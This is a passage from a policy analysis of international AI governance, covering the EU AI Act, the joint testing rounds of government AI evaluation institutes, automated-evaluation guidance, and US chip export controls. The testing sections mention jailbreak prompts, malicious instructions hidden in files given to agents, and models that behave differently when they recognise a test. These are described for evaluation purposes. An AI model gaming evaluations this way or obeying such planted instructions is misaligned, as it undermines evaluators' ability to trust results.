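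The EU's choice of which duties to postpone suggests that internal causes mattered more than American pressure. It postponed duties that also fall on many European manufacturers and employers, while the Commission's powers over general-purpose models started on time. If Washington had determined the timetable, the rules for those models would have been the obvious ones to delay, because most of the leading developers are American and the US mission had attacked the Code that covers them. American pressure may still have made the Commission more receptive to European complaints, and it may have affected the content of the Code more than the dates.

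The bloc stayed disciplined even though the postponement weakened its rules. No member made a separate deal or exempted its own companies, and the new dates apply in all 27 states.

### Do the rules spread beyond Europe?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford popularised the term "Brussels effect" for companies applying EU rules worldwide even though no international agreement requires it. The effect depends partly on whether a company can make separate versions of its product for different markets. A chemical manufacturer, for example, may find it cheaper to make one product that meets the rules of the strictest large market than to run two production lines. Other governments may also copy the EU's laws, sometimes because companies that already follow them want their competitors to have to do the same.

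Developers can only partly vary an AI model from one market to another. If a developer tests a model for biological risks before selling it in Europe, the results normally apply to the model it sells in Brazil too, and fixing a dangerous ability in training protects users in both places. But the developer can easily block a product, turn off a feature or change the licence in just one region.

Meta's licence for Llama 4, a family of models released in April 2025, allowed most people to download and modify the models, but not individuals living in the EU or companies based there. The AI Act is unlikely to be the only reason, because its duties for general-purpose models did not start until August, and Meta was also in a long dispute with European regulators about training on personal data. OpenAI released its video generator, Sora, in the EU in February 2025, nearly three months after the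 American launch. Britain waited just as long, even though the AI Act doesn't apply there.

These cases show that companies can treat Europe separately, but they don't show that the AI Act drives models away. The Act also didn't cause the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which followed the American order described earlier. The 21 full signatures suggest that most leading Western developers would rather comply than give up their European customers.

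There is less evidence that the Code changed what developers do outside the EU. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published safety frameworks by May 2024, before drafting of the Code began. The Code therefore turned some existing company practices into European expectations, and similar behaviour in other countries may come from those earlier practices rather than from the Code. The evidence for the Code's influence would be stronger if developers began using independent evaluators, before release anywhere, for the kinds of models they had previously tested only themselves.

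Other governments haven't simply copied the Act either. South Korea's law, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same compute threshold as California's, 10²⁶ operations, instead of the EU's. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had used that threshold before the EU settled on its own. Australia's planned duties resemble the EU's more closely, especially on independent evaluation and incident reporting, though both ideas were already common in international discussions.

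Even when a developer applies European safety measures worldwide, other governments get only some of the benefit. Their citizens may use a safer model, but the developer sends its risk assessments and incident reports to the AI Office in Brussels. Other governments that want to know how the model performed have to get the results from the developer or another government, or run their own tests.

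## How government institutes agree on testing methods

Governments can run their own tests on AI models, but their results will be hard to compare unless they use similar methods. The evaluation network has been working on this problem since 20 November 2024, when the US Departments of Commerce and State hosted its first meeting in San Francisco. Its ten members, nine states and the EU, take part through public institutes or government offices with technical staff. The United States was the first chair, according to DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. The UK is the coordinator for 2026.

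### From "safety" to "measurement"

The network began with a broader agenda than it has now. At the launch, members issued a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI and announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, according to a fact sheet from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In December 2025, the month NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) hosted the members in San Diego, the network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

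The name change looks like a concession to Washington. The Trump administration had already renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI in June 2025 and told it to help industry develop voluntary standards. The other members gave up a name that made the purpose of the testing clear to the public, and they may have given up some of that purpose too. After San Diego, they listed as an open question whether evaluations should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. In return, they kept the US as a member, which has most of the leading developers and which no other member could replace.

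The new name may also just describe what the network was already doing. The first joint test used school mathematics problems, and the network said then that it wasn't trying to produce safety results. Washington also wasn't the only government avoiding the word "safety", since Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Neither the British institute nor NIST says who wanted the change in its account of the San Diego meeting. Both explanations could be right, because members that were mostly comparing methods had little reason to argue over the name.

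### Three rounds of joint tests

| Exercise | Models | Tests | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading comprehension, and general questions in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore |
| Language and cyber tests, first results February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B (cyber: Mistral Large only) | Harmful requests in ten languages; two cybersecurity benchmarks | Singapore and Japan (languages), UK (cyber) |
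| Agent tests, July 2025 | Two anonymised models in each part | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; two cybersecurity benchmarks | Singapore (fraud and leaks), UK (cyber) |

The pilot showed that three competent teams can easily get different results from the same model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first reported 89.9% correct, while the UK reported 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The teams compared their code and found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different software to extract the final answer from the text. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported Singapore's corrected score as 96.2% in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

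The institutes couldn't fix the gap on SQuAD2.0 in the same way. This reading test includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model will invent an answer. The UK gave the model basic instructions and got a score of 73.3. Singapore added four worked examples and got 77.5. The US told the model to reason step by step, spent more time refining detailed instructions, and got 82.7. The institutes had made different decisions about how hard to push the model for its best performance, so none of the three was wrong. But if a law had applied extra duties to any model scoring above 80, only the American test would have triggered them.

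The second round tested behaviour more closely related to safety. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin on different computing setups. Another language model, the "judge", marked the answers, and people who knew the languages checked its marks.

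*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results were generally slightly worse in other languages than in English, and jailbreaking was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreaking prompts acceptably. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below it for the other. These figures are indicative, since they come from a single run in each language and only a few people checked most of the results.

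Some disagreements came from differences between countries, including their laws, rather than from technique. Canada's reviewers marked the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the poem was already out of copyright in Canada. A shared prompt can therefore be a valid test in one member country and meaningless in another.

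For the cyber part, the UK ran 800 attempts at hacking exercises from the Cybench benchmark, in English and Korean, and 130,000 attempts at prompts from a French benchmark. Having learned from the pilot, the members agreed on their prompts beforehand, which saved time in comparing results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

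The third round tested agents, which are models that can plan and use tools such as email or a command line. In Singapore's part, an agent passed by refusing a malicious task, ignoring malicious instructions hidden in a file, or handling an ambiguous task safely. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the stronger model passed about 46% of the time on average and the weaker one 23%. An agent also failed the test if it failed to operate its tools on an ambiguous task, so these rates reflect competence as well as safety. In English, agents failed to execute about 30% of harmless tasks.

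In the cyber part, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia first ran the same baseline and then changed one setting at a time. Changing the instructions or removing a tool made little difference. The choice of benchmark mattered most, and both models did much worse on Cybench than on Intercode. One model reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens on 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit hardly helped. The number of attempts matters more for Intercode, where one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some of its ten attempts but not on others. Its score therefore depends heavily on whether the evaluator averages the attempts or counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds.

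The members did not contribute equally to these methods. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, coded every member's documented role in the three rounds and found that the institutes leading each round also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, went from marking answers to writing ten fraud tasks with their own tools, but there is no record of it running a model. Adan and colleagues distinguish supplying content for a test from deciding what counts as harm and how to score it. A member that only supplies content is like a country in an ISO working group that can comment on a draft but didn't write it.

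### What the members agreed

The members published their first points of consensus in February 2026. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should:

- set a clear objective before designing the test
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat it
- decide whether they are measuring a model's best performance or its performance in normal use
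- check the design and results, for example by reading transcripts
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists
- estimate the uncertainty and test under realistic conditions
- consider different languages and cultures

If the pilot had followed the third point, readers would have known that the American testers tried harder to get the best out of the model on SQuAD2.0. The list sets no minimum score and doesn't require anyone to run a test.

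Besides risk models, the members left four questions open: what to prioritise when resources are short, what to keep confidential, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it. By July, three institutes had published their own answers. Canada's institute recommended being open about aims and methods but withholding sensitive material, such as data on weapons or jailbreaks. France's advised evaluators to ask first which decision a result could change, and Singapore's wrote about testing whole systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists no paper on risk models or report templates.

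That July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also completed its first detailed guidance, a *Best Practice* document on automated evaluation. It is for third-party evaluators who use existing tests and have software or another model mark the answers. It recommends that they keep full logs, record the settings and model version, and watch for models that find the answers online or behave differently because they recognise a test.

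Evaluators should also separate the questions they use for refining prompts from those they use for the final score. Suppose a model's true success rate is 60% with each of ten prompts. If the evaluator tries all ten on the same 50 questions and reports the best result, chance alone will push the reported score to about 70%, assuming the errors are independent. As a rule of thumb, the guidance suggests using 70–80% of the questions for refining prompts and 20–30% for the final score. Separating the questions removes the bias but makes the final score less precise, because it is based on fewer questions.

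### How checking the judge changes a score

Another recommendation is to check an automated judge against human marks on a representative sample. In the Japanese results from the second round, the judge accepted 359 of one model's 400 answers (about 90%), while human reviewers accepted only 319 (about 80%). The judge missed 40 of the 81 answers that the reviewers found unacceptable. In these tests, a judge often accepted an answer because it opened with a warning, even though harmful advice followed.

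The check also affects comparisons between models. The second model scored about 97% with the judge and 92.5% with people. The first model's score fell further, so the gap between the two grew from 7.5 points with the judge to almost 13 with people.

Suppose an evaluator has 4,000 answers from the first model, too many for people to read. They read a random 100 and find that the judge wrongly accepted ten. The evaluator subtracts 10 points and reports about 80%, with a margin of error of roughly 6 points. If a government will buy only models that score at least 85%, the model would qualify on the judge's score of 90%, but the corrected score is too imprecise to show whether it does. Checking 400 answers would halve the margin to about 3 points, and if the judge's error rate stayed the same, the model would clearly fail. The guidance lets evaluators choose the sample size, so two evaluators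 could both follow it and reach different conclusions.

Human marks can be unreliable too. The Japanese reviewers could see which model wrote each answer and what the judge decided, which may have influenced them. In the agent tests, Singapore kept the judges' marks out of the main marking sheet, and the two judges disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time on average, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. The tasks and models had also changed, so the higher rates can't be attributed to the better procedure alone.

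### From guidance to standards, laws and contracts

Nobody has to follow the network's guidance. It can still acquire force in the ways described earlier for other voluntary standards.

To turn it into an international standard, the institutes would have to work through SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI. An institute can advise its country's standards body and put forward its own staff as experts. If the standards bodies of the network's nine states all participated and agreed, they could easily provide the five members that must nominate experts for a new project, and they could offer a finished text as the first draft. But if all 49 participating members voted, their nine votes would be too few to block a standard, which takes 13, or to pass one, which takes 37.

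In the EU, developers could cite the guidance to help show that they are following the Code of Practice, though the AI Office would not have to accept it as evidence of good practice. An appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show internal and external validity, broadly meaning that the test was sound and that its results apply outside the laboratory. The guidance refers to this requirement in a footnote, but the Code is a year older and doesn't refer to the guidance. The guidance could influence regulation more directly in Australia, because the country's AI Safety Institute contributed to it and is due to give technical help to the planned regulator.

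Contracts may be the quickest route to common testing methods. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) is meant for evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. A hospital could require its evaluator to follow the guidance, hand over the logs and check the automated judge on a minimum number of answers, such as 400, which the hospital would have to set itself.

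### The three-model proposal

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) appeared shortly before the network's launch and proposed three ways for the institutes to help set safety standards. It rated each one for responsiveness (how quickly it could adapt to changes in AI), legitimacy and expertise.

| Who takes part | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
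|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All states, through SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability (understanding how a model works internally) |

The network is close to the first model. Its members are Kenya and nine of the eleven Seoul signatories, all but Germany and Italy. It has also been fairly quick. It produced its first detailed guidance 20 months after its launch, while an ISO project may take 36 months just to reach the approval stage. The comparison slightly favors the network, because its text is narrower than many standards and didn't have to pass a formal vote.

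The proposal was too optimistic that a fast-moving group of like-minded governments would agree on safety thresholds. The network has agreed on none. The proposal did note that most institutes would need wider mandates and more staff, which would depend on political will. The Trump administration instead gave the American institute a mandate centred on voluntary standards and US interests.

The institutes have not produced the second model. China is not a member, so any exchange of test methods between the United States and China depends on separate talks. The third model continues at SC 42, which grew from 39 participating members in August 2024 to 49 in 2025. Under the proposal, the three models were meant to work together, and the small group would send its texts to SC 42 for wider approval. The July guidance would be a reasonable first candidate.

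### Is the network a bloc?

The network's members defend no common position, so it is not a bloc in the strict sense. Australia plans compulsory duties for developers, the EU already enforces some, and the United States relies on voluntary testing. Members would face no penalty for ignoring the guidance.

In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI pledged to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, and for high scientific standards. It wants the resulting practices to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. Other members presumably pursue national interests too, even if they don't say so.

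The United States has had considerable influence without leading the later tests. It contributed to the analysis of the cyber tests in early 2025 but isn't among the listed participants in the language or agent tests, though the UK-led cyber part of the agent tests used CAISI's version of Cybench. NIST presents the San Diego consensus as reflecting many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2. The network's July document explicitly builds on that draft. In the earlier example of two rival tests, the side that committed first could get its own test adopted, and CAISI gained a similar advantage by having a text ready. Other members also shaped the July document, which recommends software from Britain and Singapore and draws on a British protocol for its advice on dividing up the questions.

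Technical agreement seems able to survive political division. In February 2025, the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, but the network presented its language and cyber results in Paris that same week, with American input. Ten months later, CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. The bargaining theory helps explain this. Once everyone uses the same method, a member that switches alone mostly makes its own results harder to compare, so the agreement needs little enforcement. A shared method could also help members that later want to act as a bloc, because a developer is more likely to accept one shared test than several different ones.

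An opposing argument is that the network survives because it avoids work that would force its members to choose. The July guidance excludes tests of safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave. It also excludes the interpretation of results, so governments can't use it to decide which score is too dangerous. The US absence from the tests of harmful behaviour is consistent with this argument, although the US administration and the American institute's mandate were also changing at the time.

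The second case explains the guidance's limits better, but some of those limits have practical causes. Automated tests are cheaper and easier to standardise than studies with human volunteers, so it makes sense for a new evaluator to start with them. The members plan to address agents next, where it will be harder to keep method separate from policy. If governments attached duties to a score on hacking tasks like Intercode's, a government that wanted to spare its developers those duties would have a reason to argue for allowing fewer attempts at each task, which would tend to lower scores.

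## How access to chips is used to build a coalition

A state that controls the supply of advanced chips has a lot of leverage over other governments, whereas the evaluation network has little to withhold from those that ignore its guidance. The state can sell chips freely to governments that accept its security and export rules and restrict sales to everyone else. This gives a coalition the kind of members-only benefit that kept all 20 states together in the testing example.

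The strength of the offer depends on how much membership improves a government's chances of getting chips. Suppose a state gains 20 from a supply of chips and loses 8 by following the supplier's rules. If members always get the chips and outsiders never do, joining is worth a net 12. Now suppose members get them nine times in ten, while outsiders still get them half the time through licences, middlemen or smuggling. Joining is then worth 18 − 8 = 10, and staying out is also worth 10. For joining to be the better choice, membership has to improve the state's chances by more than 8/20, or 40 percentage points.

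The United States can make such an offer even though factories in Taiwan produce most of the chips. American companies such as Nvidia design them, and the "foreign direct product rule" extends US export law to many goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* points out that the rule can cover a product that has no American parts and never enters the United States.

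### The rules that come with the chips

Compute standards cover hardware and its users, not how AI models behave. Some deal with data-centre security, including the guards, access controls and network protections that stop thieves from taking chips or copying a model's weights. Others require companies to report large clusters of chips so that governments know who could train a frontier model.

A supplier may also want to check where its chips are. Inspectors can visit, or a server at a known location can send a chip a signal and time the reply. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the signal can't have travelled more than about 1,500 km there and back, so the chip is within about 750 km of the server.

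A chip can stay in Malaysia while a company in China uses it over the internet, so suppliers also want data centres to check their customers, including who owns them. These "know your customer" checks resemble the ones banks use against money laundering.

### The diffusion rule

The Biden administration tried to apply such conditions worldwide. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, sorted countries into three tiers.

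| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the UK | Few limits for companies based there |
| 2 | Most other states, including India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | About 50,000 chips per country for 2025–2027, measured in Nvidia H100s, with extra allowances for small orders and approved data centres |
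| 3 | China, Russia and other states under US arms embargoes | Licences normally refused |

A government in the second tier could double its country's chip limit by signing an agreement with the United States on security and export controls. Data-centre operators could get more chips by meeting American security and reporting requirements. Approved companies from the first tier could also build data centres in second-tier countries, but could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one of them. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models.

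The rule never came into practice, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce it. We therefore can't tell whether states would have accepted the conditions to get more chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note, mentions protests from industry and from US partners and allies. The protests suggest that many partners resented the limits. A state in the second tier had good reason to, since it would have needed Washington's approval for chips it could previously buy freely.

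The administration promised a replacement but took 18 months to produce one. In the meantime, companies in Singapore and several other countries could buy advanced chips without a licence, and Chinese companies could rent the computing power. Governments that might have accepted conditions in return for chips could get them without accepting any.

### From Pax Silica to San Francisco

Pax Silica began in December 2025 as a broader arrangement covering the whole supply chain. KBS World's *Pax Silica* reports that Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the UK signed its founding declaration with the United States. The Netherlands and the UAE attended the launch but did not sign. The declaration covered minerals, semiconductors, data infrastructure and software, and promised joint responses to unfair trade practices such as dumping. It also aimed to reduce "coercive dependencies",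 meaning reliance that suppliers could use to apply pressure.

On 15 November 2026, ten participants signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, at a meeting that the US State Department convened. They were the seven original signatories plus India, Qatar and the UAE. Five of the ten had been in the second tier of the diffusion rule, so Pax Silica brought together states that the rule would have treated very differently.

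The full text, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), mostly sets out shared definitions. "Sensitive technologies" include goods, software and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a military advantage or undue economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy systems and communications networks that AI supply chains depend on. The signatories call protecting both a "shared endeavor" and support cooperation in enforcing their "respective policies". They also resolve to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five:

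- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- use of AI in important sectors
- cooperation across the AI supply chain
- "safe harbors" and supply-chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

The declaration leaves each government free to keep its own export rules. It contains no deadlines, penalties or promised quantities of chips, and it doesn't require anyone to change a law. The participants also compromised on what to call the technology. President Trump has ordered the US government to call AI "super intelligence", and a footnote explains that for some participants the term means artificial intelligence.

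The working groups could still produce something more demanding. According to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), officials discussed what the proposed groups could deliver over the next six months. A shared definition of sensitive technology would be a useful starting point for matching export controls, because governments can't easily coordinate restrictions on goods they define differently. For now, the signatories have given up very little to defend a common position, so they are not yet a bloc in the strict sense.

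### The November chip rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a new chip rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), dated 15 November, the day of the declaration. The bureau filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's official text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), confirms the main points in the press reports. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, which the bureau considers unusually likely to be used for diverting chips elsewhere. They don't need one for chips going to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, as long as they report the shipments. These monthly reports must identify the companies involved,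 the destination, the product and the quantity, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Chips for a data centre in any country need a separate licence if the data centre provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers, for a score of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s.

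A cluster of 750 H100s is small by frontier standards. Running at 40% of its top speed for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, it would need about 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A customer can't avoid the limit by spreading its work over several connected data centres, because the rule counts them together. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the diffusion rule's licence exemption for small orders would have let companies export more than twice as much.

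Exporters must also find out from foreign data centres how they check their customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says an exporter is presumed to know that a restricted company will use the chips if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information. Data centres that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The official text doesn't delay the whole rule by 90 days, though The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* says it does.

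### What membership bought Singapore

Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration and then faced the same new licence requirement as four countries that hadn't. Membership in Pax Silica did not give it easier formal access to chips than Malaysia or Thailand. An American cloud company with a data centre in Singapore can avoid the requirement, but a Singaporean competitor there can't. For these purchases, a company's nationality matters more than whether its host government belongs to Pax Silica.

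The rule may also cause problems for other signatories. Holland & Knight say it makes it harder for Israeli chip designers without prior US government approval to have advanced chips manufactured. They also describe a new licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for certain approved companies. The UAE's position is less clear, because the bureau's summary lists only the other five countries as new destinations.

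Treating Singapore this way is defensible, because a members-only benefit is worth little if members pass it on. The bureau was also responding to a particular problem, as authorities in both countries were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales in 2025, but data centres there used only 1% of the chips, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Most of the rest went straight to other countries, which makes the chips harder to track but isn't by itself evidence of smuggling.

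This defence explains the licences better than it explains the American exemption. The separate control on serving Chinese customers also applies to American data-centre operators, so Washington evidently thinks they could pose some risk. Exempting them from the destination licences may just reduce paperwork for companies that US authorities can supervise more easily. The exemption also gives them an advantage over local competitors, which makes membership less attractive to a government that wants its own AI industry.

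Membership could still help with individual licences. Officials will consider how effective a country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with US enforcement. On 17 November, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to facilitate US checks on how companies there use chips. Singaporean and American officials agreed the same day to work on continued "trusted access" to US technology, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

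Singapore allowed an American inspection of Megaspeed in June 2025, before Pax Silica existed, so Wong's offer does not prove that the threat worked. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* reports that Singapore had also asked US authorities for help after struggling to get information from Supermicro, an American server maker. Singapore's home affairs ministry said the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to assist.

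Licence decisions will provide better evidence of whether joining Pax Silica helps a country buy chips. In the earlier example, membership had to raise the chance of getting chips by 40 percentage points to be worthwhile. If officials approve 90% of applications for Singapore and 50% for Malaysia, signing may have been worthwhile, although Singapore's stronger enforcement record could explain some or all of the gap. If they approve both at the same rate, Singapore will have gained no visible advantage in buying chips, whatever else it gets from the coalition.

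### A coalition for rules on models

Some AI executives want a US-led coalition to cover models as well as chips. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis called for a US-led coalition at a private lunch with political leaders during the June 2026 G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and Google DeepMind CEOs push for US-led global AI coalition* cites a CNBC report based on unnamed sources. Amodei reportedly wanted cooperation on safe access to advanced models, along with trade rules for chips and other hardware that excluded China. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman proposed an international forum with shared testing standards.

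Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition. Amodei's interest was partly practical, since Anthropic was then negotiating with the Trump administration over the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The proposal would have joined access to hardware with rules for the models that run on it, which governments have so far kept separate. Five months later, the San Francisco Declaration addressed the supply chain but set no rules for models, and Canada didn't sign it.

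Asked about the San Francisco Declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the technology should benefit all humanity and opposed "closed, exclusive groupings", in the words of VOA (2026). The State Department had said at Pax Silica's launch that it did not aim to isolate any one country. That statement is hard to reconcile with Amodei's reported proposal, or with a chip rule aimed mainly at Chinese companies, though neither is part of Pax Silica.

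China has used similar leverage. In October 2025, it announced export controls that would have covered some products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, then suspended them after talks with Washington. Both governments seem to object more to depending on each other for supplies than to using supplies as leverage.

The United States still allows some chip sales to China. A rule published in January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) lets companies apply to sell certain chips there if their shipments don't exceed half the volume they supply for use in the United States. The buyer must screen its remote users, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* cites congressional data showing that the administration approved nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and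 May 2026. The approved chips may not all have been delivered, and they aren't Nvidia's best. Still, a partner government may wonder why it should accept more conditions when the coalition's main rival can also get licences.

### Suppliers with leverage of their own

American chip designers still depend on Dutch lithography machines, Japanese materials, South Korean memory and Taiwanese factories. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan signed the San Francisco Declaration.

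Washington has had to take these suppliers into account. When it tightened controls on chipmaking equipment in October 2023, Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* described part of the change as an apparent attempt to match recent Japanese and Dutch restrictions. In December 2024, Washington extended its controls to much of the equipment made abroad. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had comparable controls, but not South Korea.

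Japan and the Netherlands thus kept control of their own exports by adopting rules that Washington could accept. This fits the bargaining theory, since a supplier whose inputs P can't replace has leverage even without a bloc. Taiwan's inputs are at least as hard to replace, but it depends on American support for its defence, so it would find it much harder to threaten to withhold chips from the United States.

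### Smuggling and changing rules

Smuggling weakens the incentive to join the coalition, because countries outside it can still get some chips. Suppose a smuggler earns $1 million if a shipment gets through and loses $4 million if the authorities catch it. Smuggling is then profitable on average if they catch fewer than one shipment in five. Reporting requirements and customer checks make smugglers more likely to be caught, but they also cost honest buyers money.

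Enforcement has become more visible. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro in a smuggling case, and in November the government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist over alleged diversion of chips to China. These cases don't show how many chips smugglers move. Much of the access that the controls failed to block was also legal, because until the November rule a data centre in South-East Asia could rent computing power to companies such as Alibaba or ByteDance.

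Partners also have to consider whether the rules will last. Washington announced a worldwide system in January 2025, abandoned it in May, and introduced different restrictions in November 2026. WilmerHale doubts that the bureau has legal authority for every part of the new rule. Its reasons are that the bureau had advised that providing computing power was outside its export regulations, and had supported a bill to extend its powers that has still not become law. A data centre might spend heavily on new security and customer checks before a court or the next administration removes the requirement.

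### Chips without safety tests

So far, agreement on supply chains hasn't led to agreement on testing models. The San Francisco declaration doesn't mention a testing requirement, although six of its signatories (Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US) belong to the evaluation network and so already had institutes that could have advised on one. Australia and Singapore had signed the September call for testing before release, but apparently didn't make such testing a condition of signing in San Francisco. The working group on AI security could take up protection against theft or sabotage without considering whether a model is safe to release.

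In principle, a chip supplier could require safety tests just as it requires customer checks. This would give companies that need many new chips a strong incentive to test, and reports of large clusters would help governments find the developers that ought to be testing. The requirement would have less effect on a developer that already has enough chips. It would also add to the cost of joining the coalition. If testing cost a state another 4 in the earlier example, joining would be worthwhile only if it improved the state's chances of getting chips by more than 60 percentage points, instead of 40.

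The United States is also unlikely to impose that condition, because its own testing of frontier models is mostly voluntary. It would be asking partners to demand more of developers than it does itself, and most of the leading developers are American. For now it is discussing with China how to test advanced models, including at talks around the Shenzhen summit, while its chip coalition works on ports, minerals and data centres.

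## Middle-power coalitions and the US-China channel

Most governments that want AI models tested before release are outside the chip coalition. Of the 20 states that signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at its launch, only Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) also signed the San Francisco Declaration two months later. The other 17 are trying to influence models that mostly come from two countries outside their group, and they disagree about how.

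### What the two calls ask for

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the September call at UN headquarters in New York, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The text, about a page long and published by the President of the Republic of Finland, says companies should adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. The signatories addressed this request to companies, which can't pass laws, so it's unclear who would make the tests mandatory, and a developer could claim to meet the request with an internal rule.

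The signatories also want governments to coordinate their standards, share serious incident reports, and make sure every region has access to evaluators it can trust. They ask UN members to explore an institution that could, among other things, "enable verification". Verification means that someone other than the developer confirms that the developer has done what it promised. The call does not specify who would inspect, what they would examine, or which capabilities would trigger a meeting of states.

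The two founders preferred different forums. Stubb told Politico that he would like a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of the UN connection. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which relays the interview, interprets this as a reference to President Trump. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 would take up the subject, because those groups are more focused than the UN. The IAEA's approach would be hard to apply to AI, because its inspectors track nuclear material, which is difficult to produce, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them in hours. Inspectors could more easily count chips in large data centres.

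French President Emmanuel Macron convened about 50 participants on 9 November, some by video, in a meeting that produced the Paris Call. The Paris Call says more than the September call about what each party should do. According to ABC Color, developers promised to publish their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, build ways of shutting them down, and strengthen internal oversight. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

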